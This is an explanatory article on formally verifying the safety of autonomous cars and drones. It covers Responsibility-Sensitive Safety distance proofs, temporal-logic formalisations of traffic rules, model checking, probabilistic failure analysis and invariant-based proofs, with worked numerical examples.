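# Formal verification of safety in autonomous systems, and why generative AI resists it

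## What it means to prove that a machine is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a proof checked by computer, that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Chip designers use it routinely, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and computer scientists have applied it to seL4, a complete operating-system kernel. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a car, drone or aircraft computer, that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Because its mistakes can injure people, engineers have tried to get the same kind of guarantee for it, and they have succeeded for many of its parts. Nobody has obtained such a guarantee for a general-purpose generative model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, images or code.

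### The three parts of a proof

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the car in front may brake at any moment. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) sets out a theorem about how large the gap between them must be. Researchers at Mobileye and Intel first published the theorem as part of a set of driving rules meant to guarantee mathematically that obeying them prevents collisions.

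The proof relates a system model, a specification and some assumptions. The system model describes the machine and its surroundings mathematically, in this case as two cars, each a point on a line with a position and a speed. The rear car has a fixed response to danger, which is to brake after a short delay, firmly but comfortably, until it stops. The specification is the property to be proved, written in a formal language. Here, it states that the front car's position is always greater than the rear car's. The assumptions are conditions accepted without proof. In Hasuo's example values, the rear car starts to brake within 0.3 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that delay and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

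Write v for the rear car's speed, w for the front car's speed, ρ for the delay, a for the acceleration during the delay, and b and B for the braking rates of the rear and front cars. The theorem then guarantees that no collision occurs if the gap is positive at the start and

gap > v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

The rear car covers v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² before it brakes and (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) while it brakes. The front car covers w² / (2B) before it stops. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car needs 59.1 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the gap must exceed 34.1 metres.

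The front driver can brake in infinitely many ways, and the proof has to cover them all. It does so by considering the worst case, in which the front car brakes at full strength from the start and the rear car accelerates for the whole delay. If the cars don't collide in that case, they won't collide in any milder one. Since the front car brakes harder, once the rear car is faster it stays faster until it stops. The gap therefore cannot shrink and then grow, so it must be smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. The condition keeps the gap positive at both times.

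The theorem could not be proved without assumptions. Hasuo gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles, which cannot avoid a crash if they close in. Hasuo also excludes a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly. More ordinary failures probably matter more. Suppose the front car has better brakes than the model allows and slows at 10 m/s². It stops in 20 metres, which raises the required gap to 39.1 metres, so a car following at 35 metres, as the theorem permits, can hit it. Such a crash would not disprove the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the front car brakes less sharply.

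Authors divide the verification problem slightly differently. Seshia and colleagues list a system, an environment and a property, from which a verifier computes a yes or a no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from the claim that a model M satisfies a property P, and adds a description of the environment, E, to make the assumptions explicit. This description matters for robots because, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out, their designers know the surroundings only in part, whereas programmers define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed and known machine. FMAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, still lists changing surroundings among its key challenges in 2026.

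A whole claim of this kind can fit on one line. For a car with adaptive cruise control, *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) has

Safe → [(ctrl; α)*] Safe

where "Safe" means that the gap is at least some minimum distance, "ctrl" is a decision by the controller and α is the motion of the cars. In words: if the gap is safe at the start, it is still safe after any number of rounds of deciding and moving. The star stands for "any number", and no list of tests can supply it.

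### Proof and testing

A test runs the system from one starting point against one behaviour of the surroundings. For example, *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) simulates a car following another at 20 m/s with a gap of 26 metres. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, and the follower stops 6 metres behind it. The initial gap is well short of the 34.1 metres required with Hasuo's values, but the two results are compatible because the simulated follower can brake at 8 m/s² and the car in the theorem at only 4 m/s². Someone who saw only the successful run would not know that the follower's brakes made the difference, or what would happen on a wet road.

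Running more tests has limited value because there are so many possible drives. The simulation advances in half-second steps. If the leader can only brake, hold its speed or speed up at each step, a ten-second drive has 3²⁰ versions, about 3.5 billion, for a single starting gap and pair of speeds. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", a line quoted in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025).

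*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) says the logical approach gives strong guarantees, because logical proofs never go wrong, and a step-by-step record of the argument that people can inspect. This is true of theorems, but a safety proof is about a model of the machine, while a test can involve the real one, with its worn brakes and dirty sensors. Roboticists call the mismatch between model and world the reality gap. Even tests in a crude simulation can find many faults. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) describe a study in which such a simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. A machine that has been proved safe therefore still needs testing, and the assumptions behind the proof need to be tested harder.

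### Safety, liveness and what a verifier can answer

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as the rear car touching the front car. A finite recording is enough to show a violation, because it can end at the crash. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as the rear car moving off again after a traffic jam. No finite recording can refute that, because the car might still move off after the recording ends.

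A car that never leaves the garage breaks no rule about collisions, so a useful proof often has to show that a system reaches its goal as well as that it stays safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), for instance, proves that a model of a controller from the Autoware driving software stays safe, and separately that a control strategy brings the vehicle to its target.

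If a property is false, a verifier can often produce a counterexample, which is an input or run that violates the specification. For example, suppose the claim is that a 30-metre gap is enough to prevent a collision between two cars travelling at 20 m/s. In one counterexample, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car stops 55 metres ahead of where the rear car began, but the rear car needs 59.1 metres to stop, so the cars collide.

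A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, so a sound verifier will never return "proved" for the 30-metre claim. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. For any gap and speeds, a complete verifier would eventually find either a proof of safety or an example of a crash. Many sound methods are incomplete because they make cautious simplifications. For example, a verifier might assume that the front car can stop on the spot. It would correctly prove every gap above 59.1 metres safe, but it would fail to prove 40 metres safe, although 40 metres is enough. A car relying on this verifier would keep a longer gap than necessary, whereas an unsound verifier might approve the unsafe 30-metre gap.

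### The layers of an autonomous system

A car contains several kinds of object at once, and each needs its own kind of description.

| Layer | Its job when one car follows another | What it usually consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the gap and the front car's speed from cameras and radar | Learned: neural networks |
| Decision logic | Chooses whether to follow, overtake or stop | Ordinary code, sometimes with learned parts |
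| Controller | Turns that choice into braking and throttle | Ordinary code, occasionally a small neural network |
| Physical machine | Moves and slows: mass, brakes, tyres, road | Physics, in the form of differential equations |
| Monitor | Checks the safe gap during the drive and can trigger braking | A short piece of ordinary code |

Middleware, such as the Robot Operating System (ROS), connects a robot's decision-making software to its hardware. Luckcuck and colleagues observe that developers often also assume this middleware is sound.

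Engineers join the layers by giving each component a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) recommends this style partly because each component can then have the proof method that suits it. For example, if perception guarantees an estimate of the gap within 2 metres of the truth, the controller has to keep a measured gap of 36.1 metres to ensure a true gap of at least 34.1.

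Perception's side of the contract is hard to write. A programmer can write down what a braking routine should do, but Seshia and colleagues asked in 2016 what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Ten years later, Farrell and colleagues still count perception among the things that existing specification languages do not capture.

### What researchers have verified in robotics

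Luckcuck and colleagues found 63 relevant papers from 2007 to 2018. The work they describe includes checks that a pilotless aircraft follows the rules of the air, that a home-assistant robot keeps the home's occupant safe, that a surgical robot's control algorithm is correct, and that a wheeled robot avoids fixed and moving obstacles. Thirty-two papers used model checking, which automatically searches every state of a system model for a violation. Three used theorem proving, in which a small trusted program checks every step of a logical proof. Another three used runtime monitors, which check a property while the system runs. Luckcuck and colleagues attribute the popularity of model checking to its automatic tools and to the ease of explaining the idea of checking every state to people without training in logic.

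Azaiez and colleagues, two of whom also led the earlier survey, searched more widely and extended the period to 2024. They kept 181 papers from 20,764 search results. Model checking appears in 130 of them, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Papers that combine several formal methods rose from 13 to 17 per cent of the total. Model checking also seems to have risen, from about half to 72 per cent, but this is weak evidence of a real increase. The new search included "model checking" as a search term, and Azaiez and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not straightforward to compare.

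Researchers in robotics have mostly verified ordinary code and physics. Only 31 of the 181 papers apply formal methods to a learned component, and no more than six of those appeared in any one year, although the trend since 2018 is upward. Machine learning is not central to eight of the 11 case studies in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. It forms weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function and feeds the results to the next layer, which does the same. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. A single unit in a braking network might compute

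brake = ReLU(3 × closing speed − gap + 5)

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, the sum is 15, and the car brakes. At 2 m/s and the same gap, the sum is −9, ReLU turns it into zero, and the car does not brake. In a real network, a training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights (3 and −1 here), adjusting thousands or billions of them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

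A neural network can still be analyzed mathematically. Once training ends, it is a fixed formula, and anyone with the file can read every weight. For small networks, a verifier can bound the output for a whole range of inputs at once. One method, bound propagation, does this by using the bounds on each layer's values to compute bounds for the next layer.

A language model is a very large neural network that processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore lead to different answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, often many in sequence,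 so it can also delete files or send payments by mistake.

The car example had a system model, a specification and assumptions, but only part of this is available for a language model. The weights describe the network exactly, though its size is a serious problem for verification tools. The car's specification compared two positions, but nobody has a comparable formula for "this reply harms no one", and Seshia and colleagues thought that formal specifications might be impossible for some AI components. The car's assumptions included a limit on how hard other cars brake, which engineers can measure, but a general-purpose model's environment includes whatever people choose to type into it.

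## Stating a safety property precisely enough to prove

German traffic law requires drivers to keep, "as a rule", a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front, so that they can stop safely even if it suddenly brakes (translation used in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020). Drivers can follow that wording and courts can apply it after a crash, but proving that a car obeys it requires someone to first decide what distance is sufficient, how hard the front vehicle may brake and which situations "as a rule" leaves out. These decisions make up the specification, and a proof can show only that the car meets the specification as written.

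In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turn traffic rules into logical formulas in four steps. They collect the rules from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, then restate each one in precise ordinary language that lawyers can still check. Next, they list the basic facts a computer must be able to evaluate, such as whether two vehicles share a lane. Finally, they combine those facts into formulas.

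The words "as a rule" are hard to formalize this way. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles them by writing the distance rule twice, using definitions from legal experts. One version identifies cars that certainly comply, and the other identifies cars that certainly don't. The second version applies only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and one of them is travelling faster than 10 m/s, so creeping up close in a traffic jam never counts as a violation. Some cases fit neither version, and the law leaves those open as well.

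### Kinds of property

Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues found in their review, *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, that most research on driving rules specifies only safety properties. The usual ones are avoiding collisions, keeping a minimum distance from the car in front, and staying in the lane or on the road. "Safety" is a technical term here, so "always stay in the lane" counts as a safety property even though drivers often have good reason to change lanes.

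Intersections need other kinds of property. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) treats a red light as a zone that the car must not enter. The car must also stay out of the zone on yellow if it could have stopped in front of it without braking harder than 4 m/s². The rule for stop signs concerns the order of actions. The car must stand still for three seconds within a metre of the stop line before crossing it.

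Other properties set a deadline. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves the car too small a gap, the interstate rules give the car three seconds to restore a safe distance. Without a deadline, the car could delay the correction forever without provably breaking the rule.

Giving way is a decision rule and takes more work to define. Maierhofer and colleagues give each approach to an intersection a number based on its signs: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 3 for no sign and 4 or 5 for a priority road. A car must not enter if it would endanger a vehicle with a higher number. The rule also needs a definition of "endanger". They say a car endangers another vehicle if that vehicle is less than 15 metres behind it and brakes at 1 m/s² or more. The car also endangers the other vehicle if that vehicle reaches the area where their paths cross within a second of the car being there, or if the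 car arrives within half a second of the other vehicle being there.

Some properties limit the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a logic for stating such limits, with conditions of the form Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − δ. If φ is "the car stays in its lane" and δ is 0.001, the car must stay in its lane with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. Proving such a condition requires an assumption about how errors are distributed, and this logic uses the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Real sensor errors may well take extreme values more often than a Gaussian predicts.

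All these properties refer to positions, speeds, signs and times. Recognizing objects in camera images is harder to specify. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a logic that can state, for example, that if software classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still classify it as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five frames. This rule requires consistency, but software that never recognized the cyclist would satisfy it.

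### Writing rules in temporal logic

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time. The simplest one in common use is linear temporal logic (LTL). It starts from basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "a pedestrian is on the road", and joins them with ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (implies). It then adds four operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
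|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and always afterwards |
| F p | p is true now or at some later time |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some time, and p is true until then |

Mehdipour and colleagues give this rule as an example:

G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on sidewalk))

In words, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. The formula is slightly stricter than this sentence because U requires the pedestrian to reach the sidewalk eventually. If the pedestrian stayed in the road forever, the car would violate the formula no matter how long it waited.

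LTL deals with the order of events but not with how long they take. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time limits to the operators, so that "slow down U[0,5] stopped" means that the car slows down and comes to a stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time limits, and its basic statements compare measured quantities. A speed limit over a drive of T seconds becomes

G[0,T](v(t) < v_max)

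STL also gives a number, called robustness, for the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. If the speed limit is 30 m/s and the car's top speed during a drive is 28, the robustness is 2. If the top speed is 31, the robustness is −1. A program can therefore search for violations by looking for drives that lower the robustness. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL was the preferred logic for road rules, largely because of this measure.

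Esterle and colleagues write each traffic rule in the form G(premise → conclusion) and put the law's exceptions into the premise. The distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues has the same form. Slightly simplified, it reads

G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in) → safe distance)

Two of its operators refer to the past. O[0,3] means "at some time in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A cut-in starts at the moment when it is under way but was not under way just before. The rule therefore says that the car must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, uses a version of this rule in LTL.

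### The minimum following distance

"Safe distance" in that formula stands for a calculation, and the best-known version comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules behind the two-car theorem in the previous section. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Since no car can stop others from driving into it, RSS aims to guarantee only that a car never causes an accident. In ordinary language, its rules are that a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. It must also be careful where the view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

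The distance formula belongs to the first of these rules. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum gap in metres is

30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 31.5² / (2 × 5) − 30² / (2 × 8) = 15 + 0.375 + 99.225 − 56.25 = 58.35

Because a safe gap can shrink, RSS also prescribes what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. After its response time, the rear car must brake at the stated rate until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. Every dangerous episode starts from a gap that was safe an instant earlier, so by the definition of a safe gap, it ends without a collision. The next episode also starts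 from a safe gap, so the argument covers a drive of any length.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the same result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Their version states explicitly that the rear car's guaranteed braking must be weaker than the front car's maximum, a condition that appears only inside the original proof. Without it, the formula can be wrong. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s that cannot brake harder than 4 m/s². Leaving out the response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 56.25 − 50 = 6.25 metres. But if both brake at once, the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres over the 2.5 seconds it takes for both to reach the same speed, 10 m/s, so a car that started 10 metres behind, farther than the formula requires, would hit the lorry.

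The constants matter at least as much as the formula:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| No change | 58.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 69.6 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 84.2 m |
| The front car can stop on the spot | 114.6 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 124.5 m |

The last row might describe a car on a slippery road, to which the proof doesn't apply. If the car's software still assumes 5 m/s², it will accept a gap of 60 metres as safe. If the front car then brakes at full strength, the rear car will hit it at about 71 km/h.

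The rear car also cannot determine every constant itself, because it cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. Assuming very strong brakes makes the guarantee hold in more cases, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if every car treated the vehicle ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for people and machines and for wet or icy roads.

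Researchers choose their own parameter values. For their interstate rules, Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², while the vehicle in front brakes at 10.5 m/s². Their formula also leaves out acceleration during the response time. At 30 m/s it gives a gap of 11.1 metres, less than a fifth of the 58.4 metres above. With either gap, an engineer could truthfully report a proof that the car keeps a safe distance.

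### How specifications go wrong

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) quotes two old questions from software engineering: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. A proof is a form of verification, so it cannot show that the specification was the wrong one. Engineers have to check for that separately, using different checks for different faults.

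**Satisfied trivially.** Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize some requirements. One was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote

F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100)

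An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a parked car satisfies this formula immediately. A car that drives at 120 the whole time satisfies it too. Every possible drive does, so a verifier would correctly report the formula as proved for any vehicle. The participant should have written ∧ instead of the arrow.

A program can detect this mistake without any information about the vehicle. Dokhanchi and colleagues built one that first checks whether a formula is always true or never true. It then looks for redundant parts, which the rest of the formula already implies. Finally, it checks for vacuity by replacing each basic statement in turn with "false" and testing whether the original formula still implies the altered one. If it does, that statement is unnecessary. For example, the part about 100 has no effect in "within 10 seconds, either the speed exceeds 100 or it exceeds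 80 within another 10 seconds".

They ran the program on 87 specifications from an earlier study, in which 20 people from a university and 10 from industry had used a graphical tool. Five specifications failed the first check, nine the second and five the third, for a total of 19. The program took about 11 hours to check one of these. The other 68 passed but could still be wrong, because a formula with the wrong speed limit would also pass.

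Some formulas are trivially true only for a particular system. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a sensible rule, but a system that never receives a request satisfies it. To detect this, the program also checks whether the premise ever becomes true in a run. Driving data can have the same problem. When Maierhofer and colleagues replayed recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles against their interstate rules, every vehicle complied with the rule about leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles in congestion. The recordings contained no congestion of that kind, so the perfect score is very little evidence that the formula would catch a violation.

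The formula for the distance rule is too weak because it requires nothing of the car for three seconds after another vehicle cuts in. The exception makes sense, since a driver shouldn't be at fault the instant someone else cuts in, but the car could accelerate into that vehicle within the three seconds without violating the formula. A separate rule must therefore forbid collisions. The version by Esterle and colleagues has no exception for cut-ins, so it is too strict and puts the blameless driver in breach.

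The natural way to find a weakness in a formula is to write down a drive that should count as a violation and check whether it violates the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues did this by hand for each of their intersection rules, including a scenario in which a car runs a red light, because recorded and simulated traffic might not contain the relevant situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) offers a more systematic source of such cases. It uses temporal logic to describe the dangerous situations themselves, such as a cut-in that leaves less than the RSS distance, so that a program can recognize them.

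Rules can also contradict each other, sometimes because the law itself is contradictory. In Germany, traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let vehicles from that lane merge in turn, one at a time. Esterle and colleagues found that the law doesn't make merging in turn an exception to the right of way, so the two rules conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts automatically by turning each rule into a small state machine with clocks and running the machines side by side.

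When rules unavoidably conflict, engineers can rank them. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, keeping clear of pedestrians ranks above staying in the lane, which ranks above obeying the speed limit. A contradiction among a proof's assumptions is more dangerous than one among the rules. If the rules contradict each other, the proof fails because no system can satisfy them all. But any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof succeeds even if the system is unsafe.

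Every specification leaves some cases out. The intersection rules don't cover pedestrians, cyclists, buses or signals from police officers, and they assume the car has an unobstructed view. Maierhofer and colleagues list these limits, so readers know where the rules stop applying.

Unnoticed omissions are harder to deal with. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject one possible first version of the RSS rule, that the rear car is always to blame when it hits the one in front, because two cars driving slowly up a hill could collide when the front car begins to roll backwards. They added a separate distance for cars moving towards each other, which includes both stopping distances. It comes to 229 metres when both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², with the other values as before. Checking the logic of the original formula would not have revealed the hill case, so somebody had to think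 of it.

### Testing a rule on traffic and on people

Checking a rule against recorded traffic can expose faults that nobody thought of. Esterle and colleagues did this with recordings from Germany and China and found errors in their definitions of the basic facts. They suggest that a violation rate near 100 per cent would probably mean the formula is wrong. Lower rates are harder to interpret. With a response time of one second, German drivers in their data broke the distance rule about 8 per cent of the time and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. In the interstate recordings, only 63 per cent of vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, even with constants that permit a gap of 11 metres at 30 m/s. Recordings alone can't show whether many people drive too close or the rule is stricter than the one the courts enforce.

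Lawyers and other experts can approve a formal specification, provided that they understand it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people judge such specifications. They showed 62 participants a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification in signal temporal logic for one team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference.

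Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Most had little background in formal methods, and those with more did somewhat better, so the result may exaggerate how badly a trained reviewer would do. But the lawyers and traffic experts whose judgement matters most for a driving rule are seldom trained in temporal logic either. They can probably judge a rule written in ordinary language and a set of worked cases, such as a particular cut-in at a particular speed, better than they can judge the formula.

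## Proving the decision logic and the control software

Decision and control software written by people contains explicit rules that a verifier can work from. The best proof method depends on what those rules cover. If the software switches between a limited number of modes, a model checker can search all its states automatically. If some failures are unavoidable but must be kept rare, a probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely they are. Speeds and distances take infinitely many values, so engineers often use theorem proving for rules about motion. It covers all the values at once but takes much more human work. Engineers also use it for code that the rest of the machine depends on, such as the core of an operating system.

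### Searching every state

Suppose a car needs to overtake a lorry on a two-lane road. Its decision logic has three modes: Follow, Signal and Overtake. The oncoming lane is Clear, Far (a vehicle is in sight but distant) or Near. At each step, Clear either stays Clear or becomes Far, Far becomes Near, and Near becomes Clear as the vehicle passes. The car goes from Follow to Signal if the lane is Clear, to Overtake a step later, and then back to Follow. The property to verify is that the car is never in Overtake while the lane is Near.

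A model checker starts from (Follow, Clear) and explores the reachable states step by step. After one step, the car is signalling and the lane is either still Clear or Far. After two steps, (Signal, Far) has led to (Overtake, Near), which violates the property. The path to that state is the counterexample, and it shows that the violation occurs because the car checked the lane before signalling but not before pulling out.

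An engineer could fix this by making the car look again, and return to Follow unless the lane is still clear. The new search goes as follows:

| Step | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (Follow, Clear) |
| 1 | (Signal, Clear), (Signal, Far) |
| 2 | (Overtake, Clear), (Overtake, Far), (Follow, Near) |
| 3 | (Follow, Far) |
| 4 | None |

The search ends when a step adds no new states. By then it has reached seven of the nine possible states, and (Overtake, Near) is not one of them, so the property holds for drives of any length. The proof assumes that overtaking takes a single step and that every oncoming vehicle is visible for a step before it is near.

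To check a liveness property, such as "the car eventually overtakes", the model checker looks for loops. The corrected car can go from (Follow, Clear) to (Signal, Far) to (Follow, Near) and back to (Follow, Clear) forever without overtaking, so the property fails.

Real models are much larger, because each new component multiplies the number of states. If the example tracked ten oncoming vehicles, each absent, far or near, it would have 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 states. With twenty vehicles, it would have more than ten billion. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Donaldson (2026) describes several remedies and their limits in a personal account of the field.

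One remedy is to exploit symmetry. If all ten vehicles follow the same rules, only the number of them nearby matters, not which ones, and this reduces the model to 198 states. The reduction is smaller when the vehicles are less alike.

Abstraction removes detail, as the example does by replacing a distance in metres with three labels. An abstraction that keeps every real behaviour is sound, but it may add behaviours that the real system lacks. If the model merged Clear and Far into one label, a vehicle could appear beside the car without warning, and the search would report a collision that cannot happen. The model then needs more detail. Tools can add it automatically, but Donaldson notes that they sometimes keep doing so without ever reaching a proof.

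Symbolic methods represent large sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. They can handle far larger models, but their speed can depend heavily on how the engineer writes the model.

Bounded search considers only runs up to a chosen number of steps. A tool builds a formula that is true exactly when some such run violates the property, and a solver looks for values that make it true. For the faulty overtaking logic, the search finds the collision with a bound of two steps but would miss it with a bound of one.

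### A drone among unknown obstacles

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) applies bounded search to a drone mission using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether formulas combining logic and arithmetic can be satisfied. The modeled drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, at most one cell per step along each axis, and every move uses the same amount of battery charge. Its fixed rules are to head for the destination, climb one cell if an obstacle is in the way, and step sideways if a no-fly zone is. The mission succeeds if the drone lands at its destination within a set number of steps without running out of charge, flying too high, or entering an obstacle or no-fly zone.

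The positions and sizes of the obstacles are unknowns in the formula, and the engineer supplies only their ranges. The solver searches for a set of obstacles and a flight that together violate the requirements. If none exists, the drone meets the requirements for every obstacle position and size in those ranges.

In one query, on a grid 100 cells wide, two obstacles and two no-fly zones could lie anywhere in an area away from the drone's route. That allows more than 10¹⁵ placements, far too many to simulate, and the solver showed that none of them makes the mission fail within 30 steps. In another query, with the obstacles close to the route, the solver found a failure in 0.41 seconds, in which a no-fly zone lay across the start of the route. On a grid 75 cells wide, it found no violation in any of 7,908 queries about safe areas and at least one in each of 4,861 queries about risky areas.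 None of these queries took longer than 7.5 seconds.

The results are less impressive than the number of placements suggests, because Ul Ain and colleagues chose the areas with the route in mind. In the 30-step query, every obstacle had a y-coordinate of at least 38 and the drone never went beyond 28, so it was clear from the coordinates that they wouldn't meet. The drone can also move at most 30 cells along any axis in 30 steps. The obstacles don't move, there is no wind, and the solver checks the drone's position only at grid points. A proof of this kind is most useful for finding mistakes in the flight rules before anyone has chosen an aircraft.

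### Calculating the probability of failure

Sensors and radio links sometimes fail, so a realistic model has to include these failures. A probabilistic model checker works on a Markov chain, a state graph with a probability on every arrow. Suppose that in each minute of normal flight, a drone lands safely with probability 0.1, loses its satellite positioning with probability 0.01 and otherwise flies on. In each minute without positioning, it regains the signal with probability 0.7, crashes with probability 0.05 and otherwise flies on without it.

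Let x be the probability that a drone in normal flight eventually crashes, and y the same probability for a drone without positioning. Considering what can happen in the next minute gives two equations:

x = 0.89x + 0.01y

y = 0.7x + 0.25y + 0.05

The first equation simplifies to x = y/11. Putting this into the second gives y ≈ 0.073 and x ≈ 0.0066, so about one flight in 151 ends in a crash. If the specification allows a crash probability of up to 1 per cent, the drone meets it. Programs such as PRISM do the same calculation for much larger chains. Azaiez and colleagues found requirements written in a probabilistic temporal logic in 21 of the 181 robotics papers they examined.

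The result is exact for the chain, but the chain may be wrong. If a drone without positioning really crashes with probability 0.1 per minute, and keeps flying without positioning with probability 0.2, the risk of a crash rises to one flight in 81 and the drone no longer meets the specification. A Markov chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the present state. If somebody is jamming the signal, a drone that has just regained it is more likely to lose it again, which this chain ignores.

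### Invariants

No search can list all the positions and speeds of a braking car, but a theorem prover can handle them all at once by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the invariant also rules out a collision, no collision can happen however long the drive lasts.

Consider a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The property to prove is that d never falls below zero. This condition is not an invariant by itself, because a car that is one metre from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s satisfies it now but cannot go on satisfying it. If the car can brake at rate b, a stronger condition works:

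v² / (2b) ≤ d

The left side is the stopping distance, so the condition means the car can still stop in time. At regular intervals, the controller chooses whether to brake or accelerate, and the proof has to cover both choices.

While the car brakes, d shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, since the derivative of v²/(2b) is −v when the speed falls at rate b. The condition therefore stays true.

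While the car accelerates, the stopping distance grows and d shrinks, so the controller must sometimes refuse to accelerate. Let a be the acceleration and t the time until the next decision. The controller may accelerate only if

v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) ≤ d

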